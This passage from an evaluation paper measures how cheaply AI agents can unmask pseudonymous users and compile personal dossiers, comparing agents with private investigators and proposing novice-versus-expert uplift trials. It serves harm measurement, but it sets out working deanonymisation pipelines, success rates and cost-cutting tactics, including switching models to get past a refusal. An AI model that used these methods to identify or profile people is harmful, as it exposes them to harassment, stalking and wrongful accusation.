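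One mistaken link can harm more than one person, as it did after the Boston Marathon bombing. Researchers should count both an agent's wrong answers and the distinct people it wrongly names, and describe those people in broad terms. Rocher and colleagues warn that even a system that is right 99% of the time may repeatedly misidentify members of the same group. People with common names are an obvious group to check.

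The number of wrong names per correct name follows from precision:

Wrong names per correct name = (1 − precision) / precision

The number of people wrongly named for each correct identification is about 0.1 at 90% precision, four at 20% and 19 at 5%. Multiplying this ratio by H, the average harm in dollars to a wrongly named person, gives the harm to bystanders for each correct identification.

H is hard to estimate, but it can be large. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition, in which an innocent man lost his freedom and $45,000. Suppose one wrong name in 100 leads to a loss of that size and the rest do no harm. H is then $450 per wrong name. The $3 agent in the earlier cost example returned 30 right names and ten wrong ones, so the harm to bystanders would be $150 per correct name. A harasser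 who didn't check the names would pay only $10 per correct name. The $150 leaves out fear, lost friendships and time in jail. It also leaves out harm to the people the agent named correctly, whom a test counts as successes.

Standard measures of privacy risk omit these bystanders too. d'Entremont and colleagues judged the risk of identification in the Google data to be insignificant because 0.094% was below their threshold of 0.47%. Both figures count only correct matches, so the 1,118 rejected matches don't affect the result, although an attacker who believed them would have attributed a stranger's searches to a named person. The team counted a match as correct if at least one group of searches belonged to the named person, so even a correct match could attribute somebody else's searches to them.

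Wrong names also matter when testing defences. Suppose a defence cuts an agent's correct names from 40 to 20 but raises its wrong names from 5 to 25. The attacker's cost per correct name at least doubles, so the defence looks effective by that measure. But if the attacker publishes names without checking them, 45 people are still exposed to harassment, and the number of bystanders among them rises from 5 to 25.

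## What agents working alone achieve and what they cost

Several research groups have tested agents that get no human guidance once they have the task. Some of these groups report enough about attempts, successes and prices to calculate the cost per correct identification. They seldom include the cost of checking the names, which is usually higher than the cost of running the agent.

### The open-web agent

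The largest such test with known answers is the Hacker News experiment by Lermen and colleagues. Of the 338 users, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and it returned no name for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%, with a margin of error from 86% to 93%.

Each profile cost $1 to $4 to run, so the 338 attempts cost $338 to $1,352 in total, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Checking all 251 names at $20 each would add about $5,000 and raise the cost per correct name to $24 to $28. The researchers write that the agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they did not time an investigator on the same profiles, so the experiment does not measure how much the agent lowers the cost of identifying someone.

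These users were easier to identify than most because they weren't hiding and each had a public page under their real name for the agent to find. The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. One targeted 25 people on academic forums whose usernames contained their real names, which the researchers removed. The other targeted the 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs.

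| | Hacker News | Reddit academics | Reddit job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts tried | 338 | 25 | 36 |
| Right name | 226 (67%) | 13 (52%) | 9 (25%) |
| Wrong name | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| No name | 86 | 7 | 26 |
| Precision | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Cost per correct name | $1.50–$6 | $2–$8 | $4–$16 |
| With $20 checks | $24–$28 | $30–$35 | $26–$38 |

Lermen and colleagues think the job seekers were harder to identify because many of them wrote about software work in general terms, which left little to distinguish one engineer from another once the direct identifiers were gone. The 90% precision for this group is based on only ten returned names, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

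Identifying people who are careful about what they reveal would cost more. Suppose the agent named only 5% of them correctly and, as on Hacker News, named 7.4% wrongly. Most of the names it returned would be wrong, and each correct name would cost $20 to $80 before checking and about $70 to $130 after. An attacker who could check the names would still pay less for each correct one than for two hours of a professional's time at $100 an hour.

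### Redacted interviews and the choice of denominator

The 125 interviews with scientists that Anthropic published are harder to score, because the researchers who tried to identify the participants had no answer key. The interviewer, an AI system, began by asking each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, so many transcripts describe work that the scientist has published under their own name.

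In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to select 24 transcripts that mentioned a published work. An agent then searched for the publication behind each one and rated its confidence in the match. It gave seven matches the highest rating, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the transcripts with the publications. The seventh project was probably still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same team.

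Li's six matches are 25% of the transcripts tried and 5% of the whole set. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 transcripts and accepted nine matches, which is 27% of those tried and 7% of the set. They judge that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but it also tried 38% more transcripts, so the two success rates are almost the same. Ko and colleagues report only that they confirmed six matches.

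None of these percentages is the true rate, because dividing by 125 counts every untried transcript as a failure, while dividing by 24 or 33 leaves out the transcripts that looked least promising. A match to a paper is also weaker than a match to a person. Some of Li's six matches were to theses, which have a single author, but a paper with four authors leaves four candidates unless the transcript reveals the speaker's role. However, if all the accepted matches are right, the three studies together identified between nine and 21 scientists, or 7% to 17% of the set, depending on how much their lists overlap.

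The rate can also rise without any improvement in agents, because some of the scientists described unpublished work and will be easier to identify if it is published. The redaction may also have been lighter than a careful publisher would use. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviews are therefore weak evidence about data that someone has tried hard to anonymise.

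Li paid less than $0.50 per attempt, and each attempt took about four minutes. One pass over the 24 transcripts would cost at most $2 per accepted match, but Li repeated the process until no new high-confidence matches appeared, and each repetition adds at most another $2. The cost for Lermen and colleagues was about $4 to $15 per accepted match. Checking a match costs far more here than on Hacker News because it means reading a whole interview and a scientific paper. If that takes an hour and an hour costs $100, checking adds about $120 per accepted match in both studies.

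Lermen and colleagues count refusals and abstentions together in the 22 cases where their agent gave no name. An attacker may avoid a refusal by switching models, but switching probably won't help when the agent abstained for lack of evidence, so the two affect future costs differently.

### The Netflix and AOL data again

For the Netflix ratings, Ko and colleagues could compare agents directly with the classical algorithm because both searched the same pools of 1,000 subscribers. The agents received only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. They could run code but not search the web. The table gives the share of records each method found, averaged over three samples.

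| Ratings known | Classical algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With six or eight ratings, there was little room to improve on the algorithm. GPT-5's clear advantage came with two ratings, where Ko and colleagues' headline comparison is 79.2% for GPT-5 against 56.0% for the algorithm. The 56.0% comes from a version of the algorithm that tolerated date errors of up to 14 days, although the researchers had shifted the dates by up to 21. The version in the table allowed for 21 days and is the fairer baseline. Using it reduces the gap from 23 percentage points to 19. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the test counted the algorithm's abstentions as failures. Claude 4.5 did no better than the algorithm with two ratings, and its result varied by about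 19 points either way between samples.

The agents' main advantage is their lower set-up cost. Suppose a specialist needs 80 hours at $100 an hour to write a matching algorithm that then costs almost nothing to run, while an agent needs no preparation and costs $1 per target. When two of each target's ratings are known, the agent is cheaper per correct match for anyone with fewer than about 10,500 targets. A company with millions of records in neat tables might still prefer the algorithm.

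Ko and colleagues confirmed ten identities from 40 attempts on the AOL search histories, where the agent had no list of candidates. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid, each confirmed identity would cost $4 to $16, plus the work of confirming it.

This figure leaves out the cost of picking 40 revealing histories from a far larger release. A blackmailer who would settle for any victim could make the same selection and get the same high success rate, but someone looking for one particular user could not, and would probably have a much lower chance of success. The agent could identify the ten people partly because it could match their searches with public records they had left, such as business registrations or listings of unusual achievements.

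### A profile is not a name

Du, Li and colleagues (2026) make the largest published claims about savings in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents that together plan the work, collect an account's posts, infer facts about its owner and resolve contradictions. They report that it is 120 times faster than a human profiler and costs one-fiftieth as much.

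AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds to profile a Twitter user and cost $0.59 with GPT-4. The researchers did the manual profiling themselves, to protect the users' privacy, and it took about an hour, which they priced at $30. AutoProfiler was therefore about 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. But the researchers also searched for information online during that hour, whereas AutoProfiler only read posts. The comparison covers only time and money, so it doesn't establish that the two kinds of profile were equally good.

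Du and colleagues deliberately gave AutoProfiler no means of naming anyone, which is the difficult step in deanonymisation. To find out whether its profiles could lead to names, they chose the ten users whose profiles looked most identifying, out of 250 very active Reddit users, and searched LinkedIn by hand. Each profile narrowed the search to between one and five people, with an average of 3.3. Only one user matched a single LinkedIn page, and the researchers could not check that match against the user's true identity. If the user had no LinkedIn page, the match would be the wrong person.

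Checking 3.3 candidates for 15 minutes each at $100 an hour would cost about $83, or 140 times AutoProfiler's $0.59, and these were the ten best cases. In a separate test, accounts with more than 800 comments could be narrowed to about ten possible people on LinkedIn, and those with fewer than 300 to 88. The difference is large, though each group contained only five users. The $0.59 therefore covers only one early stage of an identification and can't be used to calculate a cost per correct name.

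Du and colleagues also report an "identification accuracy" of 92% for the 100 most-followed personal accounts on Twitter. They gave a model the inferred facts, told it that the person was a well-known public figure, and had it guess who it was. This is much easier than identifying a private person, because there are few celebrities to choose from, and models have a lot of information about them.

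### Naming the author of a single text

The newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text each and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. This tests models, not agents, but it measures how well an agent may be able to name an author before its first search.

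The largest dataset consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the study's authors, who had been a chair of the conference, ran this part alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, for 5%.

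Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments posted after September 2026, and for 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. This is identity resolution, which could link a comment from a throwaway account to the same person's main account. The 31% is a share of comments, not users. Fable 5.2 recognised 26% of the 860 users at least once.

A model can recognise the writing only of people whose work it has probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unfamiliar writers. It also failed to identify every Reddit user who had no earlier activity in the relevant forum. Researchers can sort their test targets by asking a model how familiar each name is, because its answer predicts whether it will recognise that person's writing.

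Fable 5.2's confidence was a useful guide to which of its answers were right. Across the texts from autumn 2026, it reported a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who used only those answers would correctly identify who wrote about 22% of the texts.

The cost is very low. Desai and colleagues used a similar prompt to have models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents. If naming an author costs about the same, Sol's 22% success rate on the conference reviews would mean roughly 12 cents per correct name, not counting the cost of checking the names. However, the reviewers were published researchers in a single field. Sol would succeed much less often with people who have written little online, so each correct name would cost more.

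### What changes the result

These experiments used different targets, models and definitions of success, so ranking them by cost would be misleading. Palmieri and colleagues found no shared open benchmark for AI in open-source investigation. More than twenty of the studies they reviewed raised concerns about models inventing facts, but only one system built for such investigations had a measured rate of invention. That rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

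The choice of model matters most when there is little evidence, such as only two Netflix ratings. A well-designed system can make up part of the difference between models. When Du and colleagues used only the component that infers facts, GPT-4 identified 72% of the celebrities and Llama-3, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, identified 60%. With all four agents, GPT-4 identified 92% and Llama-3 86%. Testing a model alone may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a cheap open model.

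Reasoning effort, the amount of computing a model spends before it answers, helps mainly in doubtful cases. Raising it from low to maximum increased Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for those it rated very familiar. When Lermen and colleagues matched film discussions within a closed pool, high effort raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. An attacker could save money by using low effort on every target first and raising it only when the answer is uncertain.

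The search tool's contribution is harder to isolate. Lermen and colleagues report that they could not separate it from their agent's contribution because commercial search systems are opaque. Researchers can get some idea of it by running the same agent with two search tools and with none. They should also keep their own details out of the test. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when asked to identify the author of a text the account holder had written. The researchers then switched most of their tests to a direct connection that gave the models no account information.

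Spending more per target yields more correct identifications, but each additional one costs more. A single component of AutoProfiler cost $0.23 per celebrity, or $0.32 per correct identification. The full system cost $0.59 per celebrity, or $0.64 per correct identification. For every 100 targets, the full system identified 20 more correctly and cost $36 more, or $1.80 per additional correct identification. The extra spending makes sense for someone with a single target, but not for someone who wants as many names as possible for their money.

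The appropriate budget also depends on how much the attacker wants to know. Paleka and colleagues compared an agent with professional investigators, and it matched their score on a set of questions for $16, whereas a full dossier cost about $100, according to 爱范儿. Plotting correct and wrong names against spending would show whether the agent had already found most of what it could, which can't be determined from a single spending level.

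### How quickly a cost figure ages

Du and colleagues published AutoProfiler's cost of $0.59 per run in July 2026, but they based it on OpenAI's prices from June 2024. They note that newer models are faster and much cheaper. If prices fell tenfold, the same run would cost about six cents, and the saving over a human profiler would grow from 50-fold to 500-fold without the system getting any better at profiling.

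Cost estimates that include checking go out of date more slowly. With the same tenfold fall, the cost per correct name on Hacker News would drop to 15 to 60 cents without checks, but only to about $23 with them.

Success rates also go out of date. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified who wrote 31% of Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. Adjusting an old study's costs only for the latest fall in prices therefore misses the improvement in success rates. It can also exaggerate the saving, because a newer model may reason for longer and use more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for.

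To let others update a figure, researchers should publish the quantities behind it as well as the total. The cost of an attempt, *a*, is the sum of four products:

a = (input tokens × price) + (output tokens × price) + (searches × price) + (hours of human work × wage)

Du and colleagues report enough to recalculate AutoProfiler's cost when prices change. It used 90,755 input tokens and 9,003 output tokens per person. Their reported costs are consistent with prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which come to $0.45 for input and $0.14 for output, or $0.59 per person. Researchers would need a new run only to measure how many tokens a newer model uses and how often it is right.

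A complete record would also include:

- the exact model version, reasoning setting and search tool, with the dates of the runs and of the prices
- the number of targets tried, and how the researchers chose them
- correct names, wrong names, abstentions and refusals, each counted separately
- the number of runs per target, including failed and repeated ones
- the minutes a person spent checking each name.

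When researchers rerun an old test with a newer model, the result reflects changes in both the web and the model. A page that confirmed an identity in February may be gone by December, or a news article about the experiment may have made the answer easier to find. Researchers can separate the two effects by running both models on the same day with the same search tool, as long as the old model is still available.

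## Comparing agents with professional investigators

To measure how much money an agent saves, researchers have to give professional investigators the same job and record what they charge. Paleka and colleagues did this in a study published on 1 December 2026. Three of its four authors had also worked on the Hacker News experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The agent started with a volunteer's name and enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name. It then looked for facts about their family, relationships and home. In many attacks, a doxxer does this work after learning who someone is, so the study measures the cost of that later stage.

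### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

The researchers hired three experienced private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and set 88 questions about seven volunteers, 12 or 13 about each. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI. Antipov reports that the agent could use the public web and commercial data services, including ones that search old leaks, but no closed government or company systems.

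The investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly, taking about four hours and costing $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly.

| | Investigators | Agent, $16 | Agent, $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered correctly | 55% | 55% | 78% |
| Correct answers per volunteer | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Cost per correct answer | $41 | $2.30 | $7.10 |

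The ratio of 18 is $284 divided by $16, which is 17.75 before rounding. Four hours at $72 an hour comes to $288, so the $284 is probably all fees, and any database subscriptions are either included in the investigators' rates or missing from the total.

The same results also give smaller ratios when an investigator is compared with the $70 agent. The investigator cost four times as much in total and about six times as much per correct answer, because the agent had gone on to harder questions. The agent's first 6.9 correct answers cost $2.30 each, and the next 2.9 cost almost $19 each. Comparing costs at the same score avoids penalising the agent for continuing after the investigators had stopped.

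Giving both sides four hours and comparing their scores is the better method only for someone in a hurry, such as a crowd trying to name a suspect before the police do. An attacker can run many copies of an agent at once, so four hours of agent time might cost $16 or $1,600. A gap between scores of 55% and 78% also can't be converted into a price.

To compare costs at equal scores, researchers need to run the agent at several budgets and find the one at which it matches the investigators' score. Dividing the investigators' cost by the agent's then gives a ratio that applies only to that score. If the investigators had already reached 50% after two hours, at a cost of $144, and the agent needed $12 to reach the same score, the ratio at 50% would be 12. Nobody knows what the investigators would have charged to reach 78%, or whether they could have reached it.

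An agent and an investigator with equal scores may also have answered different questions. The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators did. If those were among the roughly 69 it got right on the larger budget, at least one investigator must have answered each of the other 54. Together, the three investigators therefore answered between 54 and 73 of the 88 questions, or 61% to 83%, compared with an average of 55% individually. If all three investigated every volunteer, hiring them cost about $850 per volunteer, or 12 times the agent's $70. Their combined score may have been slightly higher than the agent's or much lower. A client would also have to decide whom to believe when the investigators disagreed.

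The $16 excludes the cost of building the agent and checking its answers. The professional costs about eighteen times as much as the agent if the client checks neither set of answers. If an hour of checking at $72 is enough for either set, the totals are $356 for the professional and $88 for the agent, and the ratio falls to about four. If the client trusts the professional and checks only the agent's answers, the ratio is about three.

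### What the volunteers found in their dossiers

In the other part of the study, the agent wrote a dossier on each of about 140 volunteers, for roughly $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs and completed the questionnaire rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

About 80% of the volunteers found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. One dossier revealed that two of a volunteer's relationships overlapped. Another gave a home address that the volunteer believed nobody had ever put online. According to 爱范儿, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

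Nearly 97% found at least one error. This is consistent with the high ratings, because a long document can be mostly right and still contain a mistake. In the closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. If errors were independent, a dossier with n statements would have a 0.97ⁿ chance of containing no false ones. For 115 statements, that chance is 3%, so 97% of such dossiers would contain an error.

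The average dossier is 12,800 words long and probably contains more than 115 statements. At one statement per 40 words, it would contain 320, about ten of them false. Participants judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm, which would be slightly more than one per dossier. In one case, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could end a career. 爱范儿 adds that readers are more likely to believe a false claim surrounded by thousands of words of accurate detail.

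One error in a dossier can lead to others. If an agent mistakes someone else's page for a relative's, everything it takes from that page is likely to be wrong. The errors may therefore be concentrated in a few dossiers or passages, and 20 volunteers are too few to show how unevenly they are distributed. Volunteers are also better at spotting mistakes about themselves than about a cousin or grandparent.

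The 3% applies only when the agent has the right person, as it did here from the start. If an attacker uses an agent to identify the owner of an account, with a precision of 90%, and then orders a dossier on whoever it names, one dossier in ten will be about the wrong person. Almost every statement in that dossier may be true of the person it describes, including the address, so checking the statements one by one would not expose the mistake.

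Checking a whole dossier would also use up most of the savings. At five minutes per statement, checking 320 statements would take 27 hours and cost about $1,900 at the investigators' rate. Attackers are more likely to check only the few facts they intend to use, and checking ten facts would take 50 minutes and cost $60.

### The estimate of 30 hours

The researchers asked the volunteers how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier. The median answer was 30 hours, which at $72 an hour would cost about $2,200, or about 22 times the agent's $100.

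This is much weaker evidence for the figure of 18 than it seems, because no investigator wrote any of these dossiers. The volunteers knew the facts but had little reason to know how long an investigator would take to find them. They may also have guessed too high out of surprise, since a fact that someone believes is secret will seem hard to find even if a professional knows which record to order. If the true figure were 15 hours, the ratio would be 11, and if it were 60 hours, the ratio would be 43.

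The length of the dossiers may have inflated the estimates as well. Someone who writes 1,000 words an hour would need almost 13 hours just to write 12,800 words. An investigator's client may want only two pages, and a doxxer may want only an address.

Some volunteers may have erred the other way. In Antipov's account, 12% doubted that a specialist could assemble such a detailed dossier, which would make the human cost infinite for those cases. The median keeps a few extreme answers like these from dominating the estimate, but it can't correct a mistake that most volunteers share. Some volunteers also didn't finish the questionnaire. If those with thin dossiers were less likely to finish, the 30-hour estimate applies to the agent's better dossiers, while the $100 is an average over all of them.

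The ratio of 18 is better supported because it is based on what professionals charged for the work. The 30-hour figure is better evidence of how exposed the volunteers felt.

### How far the ratio of 18 can be trusted

Seven people are a small sample, and asking a dozen questions about each adds less information than it seems to, because answers about the same person tend to be correlated. Someone with a rare surname and talkative relatives will be easy to investigate on most questions, while someone with a common name and no social media will be hard. If all 88 answers were independent, the investigators' 55% would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same person. With m = 12.6 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the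 88 questions carry as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin grows to about ±19 points.

The agent investigated the same seven people, so some of this error cancels out of the comparison. But there were only three investigators, and error from differences in their skill remains. If investigators in general would score 65%, the agent would have to spend perhaps $30 to $40 to match them, judging by its results at $16 and $70, and the ratio would be between seven and nine. If they would usually score less than 55%, the ratio would be higher than 18.

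Fees vary too. For the same four hours of work, the ratio would be about 10 at $40 an hour and 37 at $150. If a study reports hours as well as dollars, readers in other countries can substitute their own rates.

Because the investigators used AI, the ratio of 18 probably understates how much AI as a whole has cut the cost of an investigation. If the same answers had taken six hours without AI, they would have cost $432, and the ratio would have been 27. Such comparisons will also become harder to interpret as investigators delegate more to agents, because the two methods being compared will become more alike.

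The rules barred the investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using some offline sources, which put them at a disadvantage compared with their normal work. A ten-minute call to a former neighbour costs $12 at their rate and might settle a question that takes an hour to answer online, so banning such calls probably makes the ratio too high. The effect of banning visits is less certain, because half a day of travel for a single fact would raise both the investigator's score and the cost. How much these limits matter depends on the attacker. A state monitoring thousands of exiles can't investigate each one in person, and a stalker may not want the target to hear that someone is asking questions, but a former partner who lives nearby has neither problem.

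The most serious limitation in using the ratio to estimate the cost of deanonymisation is that the investigators and the agent both started with a known name. They therefore skipped the stages of inferring a profile from posts and finding people who fit it. Including those stages could raise the ratio, because eight hours spent reading a long post history would cost about $600 at the investigators' rate, whereas Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 for an agent's entire attempt at a profile. It could also lower the ratio if agents fail more often than professionals when the clues are sparse, or return more wrong names for the attacker to check. Nobody has given investigators and an agent the same anonymous accounts, so it is unknown whether the ratio is too high or too low.

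Someone who wants to identify an anonymous critic and then find the critic's home has to pay for both jobs. In the invented example used earlier to derive the cost formula, a correct identification cost $525 with an investigator and $37 with an agent. Adding the measured costs of finding the home, $284 and $16, gives totals of $809 and $53, a ratio of about 15. Most of each total comes from the invented figures, so the ratio could be badly wrong.

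### Designing a stronger comparison

A better study would recruit volunteers who own pseudonymous accounts and ask investigators and agents to name each account's owner. It would need many more volunteers, because each account would provide one result, right or wrong, instead of a dozen answers about one person.

The number depends on how precisely the researchers want to know the cost per correct identification. When most of that cost comes from the attempts, its relative standard error is roughly

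√((1 − r) / (r × n))

where r is the share of accounts correctly named and n is the number of accounts. If investigators name 40%, a trial with 50 accounts gives their cost to within about a third, and one with 200 accounts to within about a sixth. At $284 per account, the investigators' fees would be about $14,000 for the smaller trial and $57,000 for the larger one. By comparison, the 140 dossiers cost about $14,000 to generate. These fees assume that four hours are enough, which they may not be for an account with years of posts.

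Hiring more investigators matters as much as adding accounts. With ten or more investigators, researchers could randomly assign each account to two of them and measure how much the result depends on the investigator. They could also ask the investigators to submit their best answer every hour. Comparing those answers with the agent's answers at several budgets would show whether the ratio rises or falls as the task gets harder.

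Agents and investigators should both be allowed to give no name, and the stated penalty for a wrong name should be the same for both. The person scoring the answers shouldn't know whether an agent or an investigator produced them, because an agent's fluent report can seem more convincing than an investigator's notes.

Professional investigators normally make phone calls, so some of those in the study should be free to do so. But unrestricted calls would involve people who never agreed to take part, and could reveal a volunteer's secret account to a relative or employer. It would be safer for volunteers to nominate a few acquaintances who consent in advance to answer an investigator's questions as they normally would. These acquaintances would know about the study and might be more forthcoming than the people an investigator would usually call, so calls would probably seem somewhat more useful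 than they are.

Finally, the comparison should include investigators who work with the agent, because clients will soon be choosing mainly between agents and professionals who use them. The agent answered 15 questions that the professionals missed, and the professionals may have answered some that it missed, so together they could answer more than either would alone. But each correct answer could also cost more if investigators spend their hours following up the agent's false leads.

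## Comparing the gains of novices and experts

If AI agents mainly help experts, roughly the same number of people can unmask an account as before, but each can unmask more accounts, whereas agents that mainly help novices may make a capable attacker of anyone with a grudge and a few free hours. To find out which group gains more, researchers need to give an agent to some of the novices and some of the experts, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results.

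### Skill levelling and expert amplification

One hypothesis is that agents bring novices and experts to about the same success rate, so novices gain more because they start lower. A novice could hand over the whole task without knowing which records exist or how to narrow a list of candidates.

The rival hypothesis, expert amplification, is that experts gain more than novices from the same agent because they can correct and direct it. An expert notices when the agent has confused two people with the same name, points it to a better source, and gives up early on hopeless accounts, while a novice accepts whatever the agent returns.

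To tell these apart, a trial also has to run the agent with nobody directing it. The invented success rates below illustrate three possible results.

| Pattern | Novice | Novice with agent | Expert | Expert with agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 10% | 50% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Amplification | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Novices misuse a strong agent | 10% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 50% |

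Under levelling, novices do exactly as well as the agent alone, which suggests that they contribute little beyond the request. Under amplification, the agent is weak unless an expert directs it. The bottom row also looks like amplification if researchers compare only the people, because experts gain 30 percentage points and novices gain 20. But in that row, the novice's interference makes the agent do worse than it would alone. Novices could close much of that gap by learning to leave the agent alone, so the result would poorly predict what they could do a year later.

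The hypotheses also imply different error rates among the names given. If experts catch the agent's errors, their precision should be higher than the agent's. Novices' precision should be about the same as the agent's, or lower if they press it for a name when it would otherwise have abstained.

Researchers have to decide in advance how to measure a gain, because the choice of measure can change which group appears to gain more. In the amplification row, experts gain 30 percentage points and novices only 10, but the novices' success rate doubles while the experts' rises by a factor of 1.75. Some studies report the odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of success (successes divided by failures) change. The novices' odds go from 10:90 to 20:80, a factor of 2.25, and the experts' from 40:60 to 70:30, a factor of 3.5, so experts gain more on this measure, as they do in percentage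 points.

The gain in percentage points is the number of extra people identified per 100 attempts. The ratio of the new success rate to the old one is more useful for costs, because doubling the success rate halves the cost of attempts per correct identification if each attempt costs the same as before. Neither measure reflects how many attackers there are. If 1,000 novices and ten experts each try one account, the novices' 10-point gain exposes 100 more people and the experts' 30-point gain exposes three. Novices could therefore account for most of the new victims even if agents help each expert more.

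### Setting up the trial

The trial has four groups of people: novices and experts, each with and without an agent. Researchers also run the same agent on the same accounts with one fixed instruction, much as Lermen and colleagues ran theirs on Hacker News profiles.

Researchers can randomly assign who gets the agent, but not who is an expert. Experts may also be older, more patient or more used to long searches. The trial can therefore show that experts gain more from an agent than novices do, but not that their training is the reason.

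A study that recruits novices needs a lower limit on their skill as well as an upper one, since someone who can barely use a search engine is a poor stand-in for most attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets both limits for an Amazon study of whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. For most weapon types, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. A study of identifying anonymous people could require everyday skill at searching the web and exclude anyone with training or paid experience in investigation.

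*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) reports that asking people how skilled they are takes few resources but can be unreliable, while rigorous tests take many. An hour-long exercise in identifying invented people would be a reasonable compromise. Experts will be harder to find than novices. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), only three of the 41 participants, who were mostly undergraduates, counted as experts in the subject. Nine counted as expert users of AI, so skill with AI needs a separate test. Otherwise, researchers might attribute a gain to investigative training when it came from practice with chatbots.

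*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring both kinds of skill before randomising within each level, so that the group with the agent doesn't end up by chance with most of the experienced AI users.

A volunteer whose anonymous account serves as the target is more exposed in a trial with many participants than in a test of an agent, because a dozen strangers may work out the volunteer's name. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for experiments on harmful uplift, lists "serious ethical constraints" on live trials among the special difficulties of studying malicious tasks. Researchers can reduce the exposure by choosing volunteers who are willing to retire the account afterwards, keeping all work on study computers, and never telling participants whether their answers were right. They can use invented people as targets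 when training and screening participants.

The time limit should be long enough that some people succeed without an agent, but short enough that the easy accounts still separate the groups. Two hours per account is a plausible start, but a pilot should set the final figure. Participants should also record their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals, as participants did in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Those records would show whether the agent makes people more successful or only faster. The agent running alone needs the same time limit and a spending cap.

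Unless participants are trained, the trial partly measures their previous experience with agents. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all 153 participants a four-hour introduction to language models before assigning them to groups, so the training did not differ between the groups. But four hours may be too little to represent an attacker who has used the same agent for months, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies offer more training.

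Keeping AI out of the control group is difficult now that ordinary search engines show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, and forbade the control group to use them at home. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group reported occasional use. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They relied partly on paying most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, which removed a reason to cheat but also gave participants less reason to try hard than a real attacker would have.

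If people in the control group secretly use an agent, the trial will underestimate how much the agent helps. For example, if an agent raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, and the control group uses it in a fifth of their attempts, their success rate will be 26%. The measured gain falls from 30 percentage points to 24, and the trial needs about 50% more participants to detect it. Researchers should still count the people who cheated in their assigned group. Moving them afterwards would undo the randomisation, since people who cheat may differ from people who don't.

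Banning AI also distorts the results for experts, because an investigator who uses a chatbot every day will work unusually badly without it, which exaggerates the agent's benefit. A ban therefore makes sense only if the trial compares the agent with how investigators worked before AI, and even then the experts need time to practise without it. If the baseline is how investigators work today, the control group should keep its usual AI tools and work without the agent.

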